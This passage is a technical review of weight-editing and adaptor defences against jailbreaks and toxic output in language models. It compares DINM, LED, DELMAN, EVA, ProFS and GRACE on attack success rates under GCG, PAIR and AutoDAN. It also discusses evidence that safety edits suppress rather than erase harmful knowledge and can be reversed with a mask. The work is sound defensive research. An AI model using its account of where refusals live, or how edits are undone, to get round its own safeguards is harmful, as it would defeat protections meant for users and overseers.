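The suffix alone, without the edit, accounts for about half of the average gain on both models. On new questions in new attack prompts, it outperforms the edit alone by 3 points on LLaMA2 and 14 on Mistral. The two together do much better than either alone, so the edit does contribute. But DINM also depends on text outside the weights, and anyone who runs the edited model without the suffix loses much of the protection.

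The comparison with other editing methods changes as well. The suffix belongs to DINM, and the descriptions of FT-L and MEND mention nothing similar. Without it, DINM leads the better of the two by 8 points on LLaMA2 and by 10 on Mistral, where the full method leads by 15 and 26. (In the paper's main results, the generalisation averages for FT-L are too high, because they include defence success. The four generalisation scores average 68.12% on LLaMA2 and 54.27% on Mistral.)

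The suffix also causes much of the lost ability. Mistral edited without the suffix answered 50.63% of the trivia questions, almost as many as before the edit, and wrote slightly better summaries than the original model. The unedited model with the suffix answered only 40.82%. A more explicit suffix, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests directly, raised Mistral's average to 98.74% but cut its general performance further. The fluency loss remained without the suffix, so it seems to come from the edit. The KL penalty made little difference to any of these scores.

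Wang and colleagues cite the random-layer result as evidence that finding the toxic region matters. On Mistral, editing a random layer instead of the chosen one lowered the average from 96.55% to 67.88%, which is below what the suffix achieves with no edit. On LLaMA2, it lowered the average by only 8 points. The random layer in Mistral was evidently layer 1, since a later comparison of layers gives identical scores for layer 1, and this was the worst of the three alternatives. Layer 15 reached 76.73% and layer 31 reached 77.57%. The researchers conclude that an edit works better the closer it is to the chosen layer, but moving from layer 15 to layer 31 gained less than one point, while moving from layer 31 to layer 32 gained 19. The last layer is unusual because the model turns its output directly into word probabilities, which may explain the result as well as any concentration of toxicity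 does.

### LED edits the early layers instead

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where to edit. In each of four chat models, they removed runs of neighbouring layers until the model answered a harmful request it would normally refuse. The layers whose removal most often had this effect, which the researchers call safety layers, were nearly all early ones.

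The researchers then looked for late layers that favour harmful answers. They converted the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities and divided the probability of the harmful answer's token by the highest probability of any token. This ratio is the layer's toxic score. If a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model then outputs "Sure", the layer's toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers with an average score above 0.5 count as toxic.

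Their method, LED (Layer-specific Editing), leaves these late layers unchanged because Zhao and colleagues think it impractical to remove all the harmful knowledge from them. It changes earlier layers so that the hidden states at layers 29 to 31 all decode to a refusal. In Mistral-7B, it edits layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15, using 200 harmful requests paired with safe answers. This is a large intervention for knowledge editing, closer to fine-tuning selected layers than to correcting one association.

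The usual measure in this work is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer. On Mistral, LED lowered this rate from between 85% and 100% to an average of 11.3% over five attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception). On LLaMA2-7B with LED, no attack succeeded more than 0.9% of the time. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations out of ten, fell slightly, from 7.26 to 7.08 for Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 for LLaMA2.

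Zhao and colleagues also tried editing single layers of Mistral with LED. Editing layer 4 cut AutoDAN's success rate from 100% to 17.7%, whereas editing layer 26 left it at 78.8%. DINM did worst on Mistral at layer 1 and best at layer 32. LED trains towards what several late layers decode to, while DINM trains towards the final output, so a layer that suits one method may not suit the other.

Editing only early layers (2 to 9) gave the strongest protection against most of the attacks, but the MT-Bench score fell to 6.64 because the model responded too cautiously to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Editing middle layers in place of some of the early ones recovered most of the lost score.

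### DELMAN returns to the formula

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, argue that fine-tuning whole layers is too coarse, and return to MEMIT's closed-form update. That update requires a subject, so they use a word or phrase that expresses the harm, such as "bomb" or "hack". They assume that nearly every harmful request contains one, however the attacker disguises the request.

GPT-4 picks this word out of each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, then writes five harmless sentences containing it. DELMAN runs the sentences through the model and averages the vectors that enter the second MLP matrix at that word to get the key. ROME averages over prefixes in the same way, but for a subject such as the Space Needle instead of a harmful word.

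For the value, DELMAN searches for the vector v that minimises

−log P(refusal | harmful request) + λ·KL(edited ‖ original on "What is a bomb?")

Every request gets the same refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The second term keeps the model's answer to the plain question close to the original, much as ROME preserves how a model continues "Space Needle is a". DELMAN then writes all the pairs into layers 7 and 8 with the MEMIT formula.

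Because the key is an average over contexts, the edit tends to return the same value for "bomb" in a threat and in a history question. The later layers have to use the rest of the prompt to distinguish the two cases. The KL term favours values that let them do so, but it covers only one form of question. The procedure's only protection for a question such as "Which city did the first atomic bomb destroy?" is MEMIT's general protection of common keys.

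Wang, Weng and colleagues tested DELMAN against the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and on Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weaker safety training. They compared it with LED, LoRA fine-tuning and SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusals during generation. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three attacks and four sets of harmful requests.

| | Vicuna: attacks succeeding | Vicuna: MT-Bench | LLaMA2: attacks succeeding | LLaMA2: MT-Bench |
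|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

DELMAN had the lowest attack success rate on both models, and it did not lower Vicuna's MT-Bench score. On seven other tasks, scores mostly stayed within a few hundredths of the original model's. Vicuna's score for answering questions about a passage went from 0.777 to 0.762, and its score for recognising names went from 0.287 to 0.254. SafeDecoding cut the same two scores further, to 0.671 and 0.098. None of the tasks targets harmless questions that contain harmful words, where this kind of edit is most likely to go wrong.

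DELMAN's lead over LED is less secure than it looks in the table. One of the four sets of requests, HarmBench, also supplied the material for the edits. On that set, LED did better on Vicuna, letting through an average of 6.0% of attacks compared with DELMAN's 8.3%. On the other three sets, DELMAN averaged 6.2% and LED 9.8%, but about half of that gap comes from GCG attacks on the JailbreakBench requests, where LED let through 34% and DELMAN 17%.

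Wang, Weng and colleagues also wrote their own version of LED, saying that no official code was available, although the LED paper links to some. Their version lowered LLaMA2's MT-Bench score by 1.09 points, while Zhao and colleagues report a loss of 0.07 with the same edited layers. The two groups may have used different training data or settings. Either way, the score of 3.70 on Vicuna is weak evidence about the original LED.

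DELMAN also reports a control experiment on LLaMA2 in which the key came from the third-to-last word of each request, whatever that word was. GCG still succeeded in at most 3% of cases on any set of requests, compared with 39% to 46% before editing. However, the MT-Bench score was 5.09, compared with 6.31 after the normal edit. Choosing a harmful word therefore protects ordinary conversation but adds little protection against attacks. Tying almost any word to a refusal seems to be enough to stop the attacks, so it is important to check how often the edited model refuses harmless requests.

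An operator would have to add edits as new attacks appear. Wang, Weng and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2 with four DELMAN edits in a row, each for a different category of harm. GCG's overall success rate fell after every edit, and protection against earlier categories did not weaken. Two such sequences ended with MT-Bench scores of 6.35 and 6.64, no worse than after a single edit covering all the categories. Protection was somewhat weaker than after the single edit, as GCG succeeded in up to 10% of cases on one set of requests, compared with at most 1%. The researchers did not test LED, LoRA or SafeDecoding this way, and four edits are too few to show much about the effect of hundreds.

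### Behaviour-directed weight edits in 2026

*EVA* builds on DELMAN. Its text version gives the same results as DELMAN on Vicuna and LLaMA2, and the paper also tests three more language models. The attacks in the DELMAN comparison had been optimised against the original model. *EVA* adds a harder test that runs GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against each edited model, as a real attacker would.

| | Original model | After the edit, old attacks | After the edit, new attacks | MT-Bench before and after |
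|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77, 6.84 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89, 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93, 7.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79, 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82, 8.48 |

Testing with old attacks clearly overstates the edit's effectiveness on some models, most of all on Qwen2.5, where new attacks succeeded nine times as often as old ones. Even so, the edit blocked most of the attacks that would have worked on the original model. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.34 to 0.58 points on four of the five models, so Vicuna's result in the DELMAN paper was the exception.

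*EVA* also reports that a short, fixed refusal works much better than detailed ones. When the researchers trained the edit on detailed refusals written for each request, GCG succeeded against Llama3.1 in 21.25% of cases, compared with 0.75% for the one-sentence refusal. They suggest that an edit to a few layers has too little capacity to learn many different refusals. A fixed refusal is close to a replacement fact, which MEMIT handles well, but it gives the user no explanation. The result also matters for DELMAN's comparison with LoRA and LED, because those two methods had to learn a separate refusal for each request. Wang, Weng and colleagues trained LoRA this way because they expected that with a single target the model would end up giving that answer to everything.

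The text edit took 0.4 hours on one graphics card for Vicuna, compared with 1.5 hours for LoRA and 6.2 for LED. However, it depends on a capable model to find the harmful words. When LLaMA2-7B replaced GPT-4o in this step, only about half of the chosen words were the same, and the edited LLaMA2 scored 5.39 on MT-Bench, down from 6.31.

Images are harder because the harm may be anywhere in the picture. The model cuts an image into patches and represents them as tokens, and *EVA* edits the one image token that receives the most attention from the harmful word in the text. Editing the wrong token, or too many, can damage the model's general ability. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing a randomly chosen image token stopped every attack in one test but reduced a general-ability score from 56.9 to 10.4. On InternVL3.5-8B, editing the two most relevant tokens when one would have been enough reduced the same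 kind of score from 69.3 to 45.4.

A second method from 2026 builds on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs to push it towards some behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts this steering into permanent edits to the weights of individual components. Its safety test used harmful requests under two attacks, GCG and the stronger ADV-LLM, on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The edited models refused more often than models treated with competing methods, with similar or better scores on unrelated tasks. The safety score is the share of answers that are refusals, so meaningless text that a harm classifier might pass as safe should not raise it.

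## Toxic directions in the weights, and whether edits erase them

A model that stops giving unsafe answers may have lost the information needed to produce them, which researchers call erasure, or it may still hold that information but no longer use it, which they call suppression or bypassing. Suppressed behaviour can return when something disturbs the suppression, so an operator needs to know which outcome an edit achieves. Research on this question began with toxic text and the weights that promote it.

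### Value vectors that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for such weights in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They first trained a linear classifier, called a probe, using 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. Its input for each comment was the average of the last layer's hidden states over all tokens. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe is a vector, and the further a hidden state points in its direction, the more likely that state is to come from toxic text.

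Lee and colleagues could compare the value vectors of the MLP layers with the probe because these vectors are added to the hidden state. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and kept the 128 vectors most similar to the probe. One vector in layer 19 made swear words more likely, along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely.

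To test whether these directions affect the output, the researchers used 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 vector from the last hidden state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to about 23.5. These results show that the direction matters for toxic output, but not that one value vector in layer 19 is responsible, because the subtraction acts on the hidden state regardless of what put the toxic component there.

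Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The activations of those vectors fell instead, because the hidden states matched the toxic keys less closely.

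The shift in the hidden states came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most value vectors are nearly inactive on any one prompt, which in GPT-2 means their activations are slightly negative instead of zero. If such an activation is −0.1 and training changes the value vector by −d, the layer's output changes by +0.1d. Thousands of these contributions add up to what Lee and colleagues call an "offset", which moves the hidden state away from the regions that trigger toxic value vectors. Lee and colleagues were able to bring the toxicity back by enlarging just seven toxic keys.

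### How much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this account on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which shares an author, Andrew Lee, with the earlier paper. They too found that DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged, but they dispute that it works mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons (a neuron here is one key with its value).

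The researchers ran each original model with the activations of its toxic neurons set to their post-DPO averages and everything else unchanged. If DPO worked through those neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. They used two definitions of toxic neurons: the 256 whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe, and the smaller number whose value vectors promoted recognisably toxic words. The table gives the reduction in toxicity as a percentage of the reduction DPO achieved.

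| Neurons changed | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 closest to the probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Those favouring toxic words | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The original account therefore fits GPT-2 medium, the model it was based on, better than it fits the others, but even there it leaves three quarters of the effect unexplained. Yang and colleagues found that DPO shifts activations slightly across all the MLP neurons, so that between 52% and 58% of them contribute less to the toxic direction and the rest contribute more.

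They sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from the probe and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO levels lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This is partly because the researchers selected neurons they already knew had moved away from toxicity. The grouping also assumes that toxicity is a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many value vectors counted as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another.

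These experiments measure how far DPO relies on toxic neurons, not how much toxic text would remain if an editor deleted those neurons. Still, they give little reason to expect that removing a few dozen value vectors would detoxify a 7-billion-parameter model.

### ProFS projects toxic directions out of the weights

An editor can also target directions instead of individual neurons. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which needs no gradient training. ProFS uses the pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences that Lee and colleagues created, and edits each layer, from the middle of the model upwards, in four steps.

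1. ProFS computes one vector per sentence from the model's activations. It stacks the vectors of the toxic sentences as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and those of their non-toxic partners as the rows of X⁻. The difference is T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻. Much of what the two sentences share, such as their topic, cancels out.
2. It averages the non-toxic vectors to get the corpus mean μ, and removes the component along μ from every difference: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
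3. It applies singular value decomposition to T, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … that account for most of the differences, in descending order. It keeps the first k and builds the projection matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ. Uppaal and colleagues use k = 2 for GPT-2 medium and k = 10 for larger models.
4. It replaces the second MLP matrix W with (I − P)W, so that the layer can no longer write anything along the chosen directions.

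Suppose that a hidden state has only three components, for common words, toxicity and topic. Two non-toxic sentences have the vectors (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1), and their toxic counterparts have (9, 2, 1) and (9, 1, −1). Subtracting each non-toxic vector from its toxic counterpart cancels the topic component and gives (5, 2, 0) and (5, 1, 0). Step 2 then removes the component along the corpus mean, (4, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The leading direction is (0, 1, 0), so the edit sets the toxicity row of W to zero. Without step 2, the leading direction would be about (0.96, 0.29, 0), and the edit would mainly remove the common-word component.

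Much the same happens in GPT-2 medium. When Uppaal and colleagues converted the directions into words, μ corresponded to commas, "and" and "the". The first two singular vectors corresponded to swear words, and the next two to topics such as politics. An edit that skipped step 2 lowered the toxicity score from 48.0 to 9.9 out of 100, compared with 26.8 for the full method, but only by breaking the model. Perplexity rose to 94.9, compared with 32.5 for the full method, and one continuation ended by repeating the fragment "c0".

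With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity in GPT-2 medium to 26.8, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it to about 36. Even 50 pairs clearly reduced toxicity with ProFS. ProFS harmed fluency slightly more than DPO, which raised perplexity from 29.7 to 29.9. Uppaal and colleagues also tested four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. ProFS was nearly always more effective than DPO in these models, and average scores on seven general tasks changed by less than one point. However, its advantage may be limited to cases where examples are scarce. Lee and colleagues cut toxicity in GPT-2 medium by more than half by training it with DPO on about 6,000 pairs, although they used a different automatic scorer.

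ProFS is also robust to mislabelled data. When the researchers swapped the labels in half of the pairs, its results barely changed, while DPO's got worse. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of one row of T, but the singular vectors depend only on TᵀT, which multiplies each row by itself, so the sign cancels. (The swap still alters μ slightly, because some toxic sentences enter the average.) DPO adds up signed differences, so mislabelled pairs cancel correct ones. Uppaal and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the first DPO step follows an average of such differences, and they describe ProFS as a denoised version of that step.

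The same algebra means that the labelling has only a small effect, through μ, on which directions ProFS removes. The method deletes whatever the pairs differ in most, so the pairs need to differ mainly in toxicity. If the toxic sentences were also more informal, for example, the edit might remove informality too. Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of singular vectors can severely damage a model.

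ProFS comes closer to erasure than DPO because the edited MLP layers cannot write along the removed directions on any prompt. But attention and the unedited lower layers still can, and more than half of GPT-2's original toxicity score remained after the edit.

### Toxic memories in the early layers

ProFS does not edit the lower half of the model because edits there did more damage. But Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, found the strongest signs of toxicity in the lower half of GPT-2 XL. They used 1,298 prompts that looked harmless but usually led to toxic continuations.

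Das and colleagues adapted causal tracing by adding noise to the most toxic phrase in the prompt, since there was no subject to corrupt. They measured which restored states raised the probability of the first toxic token. For most prompts, the first six MLP layers had the largest effect. They next used MEMIT to tie the phrase to a fixed refusal, editing either the layers that tracing had identified or layers chosen at random. The table covers edits to several layers at once.

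| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Chosen by tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Random, from the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Random, from the whole model | 28.6% | 106.1 |

The paper's headline reduction, from 62.9% to 28.6%, came from editing random layers, while editing the traced layers gave a much smaller one. Hase and colleagues similarly found that, for facts, a strong tracing effect does not show where an edit will work. However, Das and colleagues saw degenerate text after the random edits, and an automatic judge rated the output more coherent when tracing had chosen the layers. Some of the larger reduction may therefore reflect broken output.

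Das and colleagues also tried to delete a toxic memory instead of replacing it, by reversing MEMIT's objective so that the edit lowers the probability of the toxic token. On 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, compared with 31.3% after a replacement edit in the same layers. Perplexity was also slightly lower after deletion, and coherence was higher. These 100 prompts may have been easier than the full set, on which the corresponding replacement edit left 53.4% of continuations toxic. "Deletion" refers to the training objective, and the results do not show that the memory is gone from the model. The effect on reworded prompts is also unknown, because Das and colleagues tested only the prompts they edited.

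In other models, the location of toxicity varies. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, studied five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found the strongest toxicity signals in early layers of TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, but in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. They then made small rank-one edits to the layers they had identified. On one of their two safety classifiers, editing MLP layers lowered the share of unsafe output by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, while editing attention alone raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that late layers usually carry the clearest toxicity signal in models including Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, though the details vary by model. A layer chosen for one model may therefore be the wrong one to edit in another.

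### Does DINM erase what DPO bypasses?

Wang and colleagues argue that DINM, the one-example safety edit, reduces the toxicity of the weights themselves, whereas DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on good answers, steer the model around toxic weights. Their evidence comes from unsafe answers by Mistral-7B. Following Lee and colleagues, they trained a toxicity probe and compared it with the MLP's second matrix, which DINM edits, before and after each treatment. They also measured how far the activations entering that matrix had shifted.

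SFT and DPO left the matrix almost as toxic as before but considerably changed the activations entering it. DINM reduced the matrix's measured toxicity by 2.72% without shifting those activations.

DINM freezes everything except that one matrix, so the same text must produce the same input to it before and after the edit. The zero shift is therefore not evidence about how DINM makes answers safe. SFT and DPO can change earlier layers, so they can shift this input.

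The 2.72% fall in toxicity is evidence that the edit changed the weights, but more than 97% of the measured toxicity remains, even though the edited Mistral gave safe answers to most of the attacks. The suffix that DINM adds to every prompt explains part of the difference between the small fall in toxicity and the large change in behaviour. The rest could come from a weight change that makes refusals more likely without removing the model's information about counterfeiting money. Lee and colleagues had already shown that changes that barely alter a weight matrix can have a large effect on behaviour. A probe like theirs detects swear words and insults, and may miss harmful instructions that are politely worded.

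Wang and colleagues call their account a "hypothetical mechanism" and say that DINM reduces toxicity only to a certain extent. Their results support the narrower claim that DINM changes a matrix that DPO barely changes. To demonstrate erasure, a test would have to show that the model can no longer produce the harmful answer even when its refusal is bypassed.

### Reversing factual edits with a single mask

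Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, ran such a test on factual edits. They used ROME and MEMIT to write false CounterFact statements into three models, such as that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then looked for a way to recover the old answers without the original weights.

Their tool is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix, that keeps the edited weights marked one and removes those marked zero. The researchers trained one mask for each combination of model and method, on up to 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. They then applied each mask to edits not used in its training. The table counts an edit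 as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the new one. For MEMIT, the mask covers only one of the edited layers.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
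| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

The paper summarises this as 80% of training edits and over 70% of test edits, which is fair except for ROME on Qwen2.5, at 68%. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. On the test edits, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases, so the mask often restored the old behaviour rather than only weakening the new answer.

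Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal. Attention in later layers then carried this strong signal to the output, while the later MLP layers behaved much as they did for the original fact. The mask removed the surge in attention and left the MLP contributions largely unchanged. Suppression would also explain why an edit often fails to change related facts. If a model is edited to give Lyon as the capital of France, the layers that link France to Paris in other ways are still intact.

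The matrix that ROME edits no longer returns the old value for the edited key, so "overwriting" is accurate for that matrix. But other layers can still supply the old answer once the new signal weakens. ROME's formula may help explain why one mask works for so many facts. Every update uses the same matrix C⁻¹ to steer changes away from common keys, so different edits may alter many of the same weights.

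The researchers also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This shows that most edits need the shared mechanism, but more than a third succeeded without the masked weights, so ROME can change those facts some other way. The researchers treat the drop as proof of the broader claim that edits need the mechanism.

Holmov and colleagues did not test safety edits, MEND or AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's null-space constraint protects other facts but does not remove the edited fact from other layers. DELMAN is the safety method closest to those they tested, because it uses MEMIT's formula. If its edits also work through an amplified signal, its fixed refusal hides instructions that remain elsewhere in the model.

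## Storing corrections in a key-value adaptor

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) corrects a harmful answer while the model runs, without changing the weights that produce it. Errors in a deployed model are found one at a time, so Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE to need only the prompt that caused the error and the desired answer for each edit. They tested it on models with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using edits that involved trivia questions, court documents and biographies rather than unsafe requests.

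### Looking up a correction

The adaptor wraps one layer of the frozen model. This layer receives a vector hₗ₋₁ from below and normally turns it into fₗ(hₗ₋₁). The adaptor keeps its corrections in a codebook, with four things in each entry:

- the key k, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the faulty prompt
- the value v, which replaces the layer's output
- the deferral radius ε
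- the wanted answer, as a label

When a new prompt arrives, the adaptor treats hₗ₋₁ as a query, finds the nearest key kᵢ and returns

vᵢ if d(hₗ₋₁, kᵢ) < εᵢ,
fₗ(hₗ₋₁) otherwise

where d is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Only the nearest key counts, even if the query also lies within the radius of a key further away.

Each token has its own vector, so the editor also needs a rule for which one to use. When the model generates text, GRACE takes the query from the last token of the prompt and replaces the layer's output at that token only. In the counterfeiting attack that ends "Step 1, I will", the key would come from "will", and that one vector would have to carry information about the whole request. For classification, GRACE can copy the value to every token, which gives it more control over the result.

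Hartvigsen and colleagues compared these choices on T5, a small question-answering model. In an early block of layers, replacing only the last input token preserved the model's original answers best and corrected errors about as well as the alternatives. In the encoder's last block the ranking reversed, but few edits succeeded there with any of the choices.

The editor finds the value v by gradient descent. It runs the model on the faulty prompt with v in place of the layer's output and adjusts v, usually for 100 steps, to make the desired answer more likely. ROME finds its value in much the same way but then rewrites a matrix to return it, whereas GRACE stores it. One edit to GPT2-XL took 0.13 seconds on average.

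The "layer" wrapped in these experiments was a single matrix, which in GPT2-XL was the first MLP matrix of layer 36 out of 48. Edits in later layers succeeded less consistently. Because each layer adds its output to a running vector, the rest of the hidden state bypasses the adaptor. This limits the value's influence, so the researchers needed an unusually high learning rate of 1.0 to change the model's behaviour.

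### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

When the model gives a wrong answer, the printed algorithm measures the distance d from the new query to the nearest key. It then does one of three things, where ε₀ is the initial radius.

- **Add.** If the codebook is empty or d > εᵢ + ε₀, it stores a new entry with the query as key, a newly trained value and radius ε₀.
- **Expand.** If the nearest key is closer than that and has the same label, it raises that key's radius from εᵢ to εᵢ + ε₀ and stores nothing new.
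- **Split.** If the nearest key is closer than that but has a different label, it stores a new entry and sets both radii to d/2.

Suppose queries have only two dimensions and the initial radius is 1. Edit A, at (0, 0), is an attack that asks how to hack a cash machine, which the operator wants the model to refuse. Edit B, at (1.5, 0), is another attack that should get the same refusal. The distance between them, 1.5, is less than the sum of their radii, 1 + 1, so the algorithm raises A's radius to 2.

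This larger radius also covers a customer's harmless question, at (0, 1.2), about how to withdraw cash. The model now refuses to answer it, so the operator makes edit C to restore an ordinary answer. C has a different label from A and lies 1.2 away, so A and C each get a radius of 0.6. B is 1.5 from A and about 1.9 from C, outside both radii, so the original model answers the attack again.

| After edit | Radii | Attack A | Attack B | Customer's question C |
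|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A: 1 | Refusal | Original model | Original model |
| B | A: 2 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| C | A: 0.6, C: 0.6 | Refusal | Original model | Edited answer |

The codebook has no record of B, because B never had its own key. In the text of their paper, Hartvigsen and colleagues describe expansion as growing the radius until it includes the new query, which would give A a radius of 1.5 instead of 2. C would still fall inside that radius, and the split would still drop B. If the operator notices the failure and makes edit B again, A's radius grows to 1.6 and the refusal returns. C keeps its answer because its own key is nearer than A's.

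*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in practice, GRACE inadvertently removes some edits when it shrinks overlapping radii. The paper's own adaptor, PENME, stores one entry for every edit, which also makes individual edits easier to remove or update.

A second weakness of expansion is that, in the algorithm printed in the paper, it leaves the value unchanged, so the editor never trains A's value on attack B. The layers above the adaptor still attend to the earlier tokens of B's prompt, so a vector that produced a refusal after A's wording may not produce one after B's.

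A larger initial radius lets an edit cover more rewordings but also more unrelated prompts. How much a given radius covers also depends on the distance function. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5 or 1.0 with Euclidean distance in their main experiments. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* also sets the initial radius to 1.0, but with cosine distance. If that means one minus the cosine similarity, as it usually does, the radius covers every vector at less than a right angle to the key, which is half of all possible directions.

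### What the design gives an operator

For inputs outside the radii, the model computes the same output as before. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) describes this as a guarantee that the model keeps its original knowledge. The original weights are always preserved, but the output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the adaptor is inactive.

With narrow radii, the adaptor is inactive on almost all inputs. After 2,000 factual edits to LLaMA2-7B, Rizwan and colleagues found that GRACE left 99.7% of answers to similar but irrelevant prompts unchanged, but only 0.2% of rewordings received the new answer. They attribute both figures to a very low distance threshold. An empty codebook would leave every answer unchanged, so high locality alone is weak evidence that an adaptor is useful.

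An operator can also undo an edit by deleting its entry, without changing the model. EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods, added rollback for GRACE in March 2024. Deleting an entry fully reverses an edit only if the edit added that entry and changed no other. In the example, deleting C would return the customer's question to the original model but leave A's radius at 0.6, so attack B would still work. The operator also could not delete B alone, because it shared A's entry. To reverse any edit exactly, the operator needs either a copy of the codebook saved before that edit or a log of edits from which to rebuild the codebook without it.

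An operator can also inspect the codebook as a list. The keys themselves are not readable, but each key's label shows what the entry is for, and an operator who keeps the prompts can see which ones share an entry. Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples from T5. One entry maps five wordings of a question about where Carlos W. Colby fought to "American Civil War". Another maps five questions about the architect of the Queen Victoria Building to "George McRae". One of these five, "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", is about the client, but the dataset treats it as a rewording. An operator reading the list could catch such a mistake.

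The researchers also recorded which held-out questions fell within each key's radius. With an initial radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries over 1,000 inputs and eventually covered 60% of the held-out questions. An operator could run the same check on harmless requests to see which entries would block them.

### What an external memory costs

The adaptor has to compare every prompt with the stored keys, even prompts unrelated to any edit. T5 ran 1.32 times slower with GRACE than without it, in a test where the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries. The slowdown stayed the same as the codebook grew, because the processor can compare a query with all the keys at once as long as they fit in memory. This suggests that most of the delay comes from adding the comparison step rather than from the number of keys. The relative slowdown may differ in larger models.

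Each entry stores one number for each component of its key and value, plus one for the radius. In T5 that is 1,024 + 512 + 1 = 1,537 numbers, so 500 entries need 768,500, or 1.3% of the model's size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, an entry would need 20,481 numbers. A thousand entries would then add about 0.3% to a model with 7 billion parameters.

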